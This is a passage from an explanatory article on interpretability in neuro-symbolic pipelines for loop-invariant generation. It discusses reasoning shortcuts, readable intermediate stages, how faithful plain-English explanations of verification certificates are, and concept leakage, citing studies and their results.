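| Add constraints to the rule | Makes fewer sets of symbols fit each answer | Some rules, such as addition, can't change |
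| Train on several tasks with the same symbols | A wrong reading has to satisfy every task | Some sets of tasks still leave shortcuts |
| Provide a few labelled examples of each symbol | Ties each symbol to typical cases | The network must represent cases of one symbol similarly |
| Reconstruct the input from the symbols | Discourages merging two symbols into one | Doesn't prevent swaps |
| Process each object separately | Prevents confusion between objects | The input must divide into objects |

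*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes the fourth remedy. Researchers have tested four of the ten strategies, including labelled symbols and labelled examples, on the driving benchmark BDD-OIA, and none of those four prevented all shortcuts.

Training on a second task can still leave more than one reading of the digits. A network trained on both the sums and the products of 4 and 5 and of 3 and 2 can swap 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 and still get every answer right, although Marconato and colleagues state that this training leaves only the correct reading. A third task, such as whether the first digit is larger than the second, would exclude the swap.

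Another approach identifies unreliable symbols instead of correcting them. A method called bears trains several networks that all give right answers but read the symbols as differently as possible. If the networks disagree about a symbol, the answers don't determine it. For invariants, one could run the fact-extraction stage several times. If one run gives a starting value of 3 and another gives 10, and both lead to "x mod 7 = 3", the disagreement reveals a possible shortcut.

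Programs have an advantage over images because a machine can check many facts about a program directly. A solver can refute "x starts at 10" without a human label, and for a program this simple, an ordinary parser can extract the start and step without a neural network. But some useful facts, such as "the first part of the array is always sorted", are themselves invariants, so checking them can be as hard as solving the original problem.

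The theory also applies most directly to networks that learn their symbols from final answers. A pipeline trained only on the checker's verdicts could learn to misread the start value, since reading it as 10 would earn the same reward as reading it as 3. A general language model has already learned something about what "start" means, so its errors may have other causes.

### The case for readable stages

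Yang (2026) argues in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* that engineers should build language models with readable intermediate stages instead of trying to explain the models afterwards. Yang calls a model generatively interpretable if it has intermediate checkpoints that people can understand without additional tools, and if later computation depends on those checkpoints, so that changing one changes what follows.

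In our pipeline, someone could correct the step from 5 to 7 and rerun the remaining stages, which would then produce "x mod 7 = 3". Interventions on features inside an ordinary model rarely have such a predictable effect. This method is less useful for shortcuts. Correcting the start from 10 to 3 would leave the proposal unchanged, so it would not reveal the false fact.

Yang argues that a single checkpoint isn't enough, because it can't show which step of a longer computation went wrong. For example, if our pipeline recorded only the facts, nobody could tell a bad form from a bad number. But Yang argues against making every part of a model readable. Language models represent far more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the concepts overlap, and giving each dimension a single meaning would lose most of that capacity.

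Yang supports these claims with reasoning and earlier research, not new experiments. Yang's checkpoints are meant to lie within a single pass through the model, such as the computation of one token. A pipeline that calls a language model once per stage has readable symbols between the calls, but each call remains as opaque as before.

### Experiments with general models

*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) argues for a design much like this pipeline, in which a prompted general model extracts the symbols and an ordinary program reasons with them. The paper compares this design with Scallop and ISED, two systems that train smaller networks for each task, on five tasks. The general models it uses date from 2024 and early 2025.

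| Task | Best trained system | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding five handwritten digits | 97.5% | 86.0% |
| Evaluating handwritten arithmetic | 96.6% | 71.0% |
| Inferring family relationships from text | 40.0% | 79.0% |
| Answering questions about pictures of objects | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Identifying a plant from a leaf | 82.3% | 50.9% |

The prompted models did better on two of the five tasks. One was the family task, which is the closest to reading a program because it is the only one with purely written input. Prompting was also less sensitive to disturbances. When the researchers added slight noise to the arithmetic images, the trained system lost 21 percentage points and the prompted one lost 6.

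Stein and colleagues also checked whether Scallop's intermediate symbols were correct when its final answers were. Among the cases that Scallop got right and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash got wrong, the symbols were correct in none of the family cases, 14% of the object cases and 16% of the leaf cases. For the leaves, the researchers relied on ten human judges, who hardly agreed with each other about texture.

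These percentages come from a biased sample. If Gemini extracts the right symbols but the program gives a wrong answer, the program is wrong. Another system using the same program can then get the right answer only from wrong symbols, as happened in one of the published family examples. The experiment therefore shows that shortcuts occur, but not how common they are among all of Scallop's right answers.

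Stein and colleagues also compared the pipeline with a Gemini model that reasoned in ordinary text on the family and object tasks. The pipeline's accuracy held up better as the problems became more complex. The program itself made no reasoning slips, the kind of error that the execution explanation predicts for models. But people wrote the program and chose the symbols for each task, and the researchers describe automating these choices as the main remaining problem. For invariants, the corresponding problem is deciding which facts and forms to include.

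### What the trace doesn't explain

An incorrect "step = 5" in a trace shows which symbol the model got wrong, but not why. The model might have recalled a similar program with a step of 5, used a number from another line, or represented the digit badly. More generally, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) write in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that an explanation built from symbols is faithful to the symbolic computation but doesn't explain how the neural network arrived at those symbols. They suggest studying the network's internal circuits as well.

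Marra and colleagues also point out that a guarantee about symbols is useful only if the symbols mean what the user intends. In their extreme example, a network must read three digits so that the first two add up to the third, and it can satisfy this rule by reading every digit as 0. Invariants are less exposed to this problem at the final stage, because the checker tests them against the program's real variables. Intermediate facts are still exposed to it unless the pipeline checks them separately.

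### Errors in the explanation itself

A person who reads a long trace or certificate may want a summary in plain English, and writing one adds another step that can fail. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, measured how often it does for certificates about financial workflows. These included inductive invariants, proofs by k-induction and paths to a given state. Their system works in three steps:

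1. A small network turns the certificate into an English explanation.
2. A second network, which sees only the explanation, tries to reconstruct the certificate.
3. An ordinary program compares the facts in the two certificates. The explanation counts as sound if the reconstruction contains no fact that is missing from the original.

Of 420 explanations, 378 (90.0%) were sound. The other 42 contained three types of error:

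- **Wrong role (20 cases).** The explanation named the right state but put it in the wrong part of the proof, for example by treating a state from the base case of an induction as part of the step.
- **Omission (14 cases).** The explanation left out some states from a sequence, which led to a faulty reconstruction.
- **Wrong structure (8 cases).** The English text misdescribed the certificate, for example by presenting a repeating cycle as the path that leads to it.

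Most of the unsound explanations were nearly right, with 33 of the 42 containing only one incorrect fact.

The best pair of general language models reached 76.1%, but the comparison was uneven because the language models had only one attempt. The small network's 90.0% came from a procedure that could generate explanations under up to 37 settings and choose between them. With a single setting, the network reached only 61.7%.

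Rodriguez and colleagues call 90.0% a lower bound because the second network sometimes fails to reconstruct a certificate from a correct explanation, as it did for 3.6% of the reference explanations. But there is also an upward bias, because for some types of certificate the procedure chose the explanation from which the second network recovered the most facts. It may therefore have favoured explanations that this network happened to interpret as saying more than they did.

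The researchers also tested whether the two networks had developed a private code that only looked like English. Shuffling the words of each explanation lowered the single-setting result from 61.7% to 6.2%, and swapping two state names lowered it to 17.1%. The second network was therefore relying on the state names and the word order, as a human reader would.

This kind of check tests only whether an explanation matches its source. If a trace wrongly states that x starts at 10, an explanation that repeats the error would pass. The check also can't show why a model found one certificate and missed another.

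### Information that bypasses the named stages

A trace can also mislead if later stages use information that isn't in it. Researchers have studied this mainly in concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "has wings", from an input and then predict the final label from those concepts. Other information often reaches the final stage too. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes two routes. If the model passes on a probability instead of a yes or no, the exact value can carry information about something other than the concept. Some models also have a direct connection from the input to the final stage.

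Leakage makes it harder to correct a model. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that replacing a wrong concept with the right one can lower accuracy, because the correction also removes the hidden information the final stage was using.

A low leakage score doesn't guarantee that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more the predicted concepts revealed about the label than the true concepts would. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and two variants scored 0.098 and 0.108. A fourth model scored only 0.002 because it predicted the label directly from the image.

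*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two more direct tests. If a model relies on the meaning of its concepts, shuffling them should reduce its accuracy to chance, and replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones should not lower its accuracy. The paper's model showed no leakage on these tests, while a model built without concept labels leaked strongly.

A pipeline for invariants can close the first route by passing on exact symbols, such as the number 7, instead of probabilities. The second route stays open if the model that chooses the form or the numbers can also see the program. A researcher could test for this by changing the step from 7 to 5 in the record but not in the program. An output of "x mod 5 = 3" would show that the next stage used the recorded step, while "x mod 7 = 3" would show that it took the step from the program.

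Removing the program from the later stages would make the trace a more reliable record of how the system found an invariant, but the system might find fewer correct ones. A model that sees the program can sometimes recover from a misread fact, and it can use details that nobody thought to include among the facts.

### The cost of fixing the symbols in advance

A pipeline can't find an invariant that its forms can't express. VerIbMC, the system of Pirzada and colleagues, generates simple comparisons before it calls a language model. These comparisons can express "x ≥ 3" but not "x mod 7 = 3" or "5x + 3y = 300". *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the same restriction for concepts, where the chosen set of concepts limits how far a model can be both accurate and interpretable.

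Letting a language model propose new forms would remove the restriction, but then the reason for choosing a form would again be hidden inside the model. VerIbMC lets a language model propose forms when its own comparisons are not enough.

A larger set of forms also takes longer to search, and a solver may time out on some of them. If it does, the pipeline no longer shows whether the form or the numbers caused the failure. For systems that reason with probabilities, Marra and colleagues note that exact calculation can become intractable as the number of symbols grows, although approximations help.

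The difficulty increases with the range of problems. Facts such as "start" and "step" are enough for simple loops, but the sorting program also needs facts about order within an array, and list reversal needs facts about separate regions of memory. Yang considers building a symbolic vocabulary broad enough for a general language model an unsolved problem, and cites Cyc, a project from the 1980s that tried to write down general knowledge by hand.

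### Which causes the stages would locate

The table compares what a well-designed pipeline would record for each kind of failure with what it would leave unexplained.

| Kind of failure | What the pipeline would record | What it would not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Misread or missing fact | A false entry, or no entry | Why the model misread or overlooked it |
| Unsuitable form | No numbers make the form work | Whether the model lacks a better form or didn't choose it |
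| Slip in a calculation | Right facts and form, wrong number | Which step of the internal calculation failed |
| Bad combination | The right clauses, joined wrongly | Why the model joined them that way, if a model did the joining |
| Limit of the checker | A correct proposal without a verdict | Which feature of the query slowed the solver |

Researchers can investigate some of the unexplained causes without access to a model's internals. To find out whether a model lacks the idea of remainders, a researcher could first ask it for 50 different forms of invariant. If "x mod m = r" appears among them, the model can produce that form but didn't use it earlier. If it never appears, the model may lack the idea, or the prompt may not have brought it out.

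Recall is harder to detect from a trace. If the program starts at 3 but the model recalls a similar one that starts at 4, the trace will contain the false fact "start = 4". But if the recalled program also starts at 3, the fact is true, and the trace looks the same as if the model had read the number from the text. Changing the program's start and running the pipeline again would distinguish recall from reading in many cases. Showing how the model retrieves a remembered number, or why it uses that number instead of the one in the text, requires studying its hidden states.

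A pipeline may also fail for different reasons than a model that writes the whole invariant at once. Dividing a task can create failures as well as expose them, as it seems to have done when Akhond and colleagues split theirs by condition. Researchers would need to run both methods on the same instances to see whether the pipeline's errors predict those the model makes when it writes the whole invariant.

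Even so, the stages would make it easier to design experiments on the model's internals. Once a trace shows that the model misread a step of 7 as 5, a researcher can study one short call whose correct answer is a single digit. That call is much closer than writing a complete invariant to the arithmetic tasks researchers have already traced.
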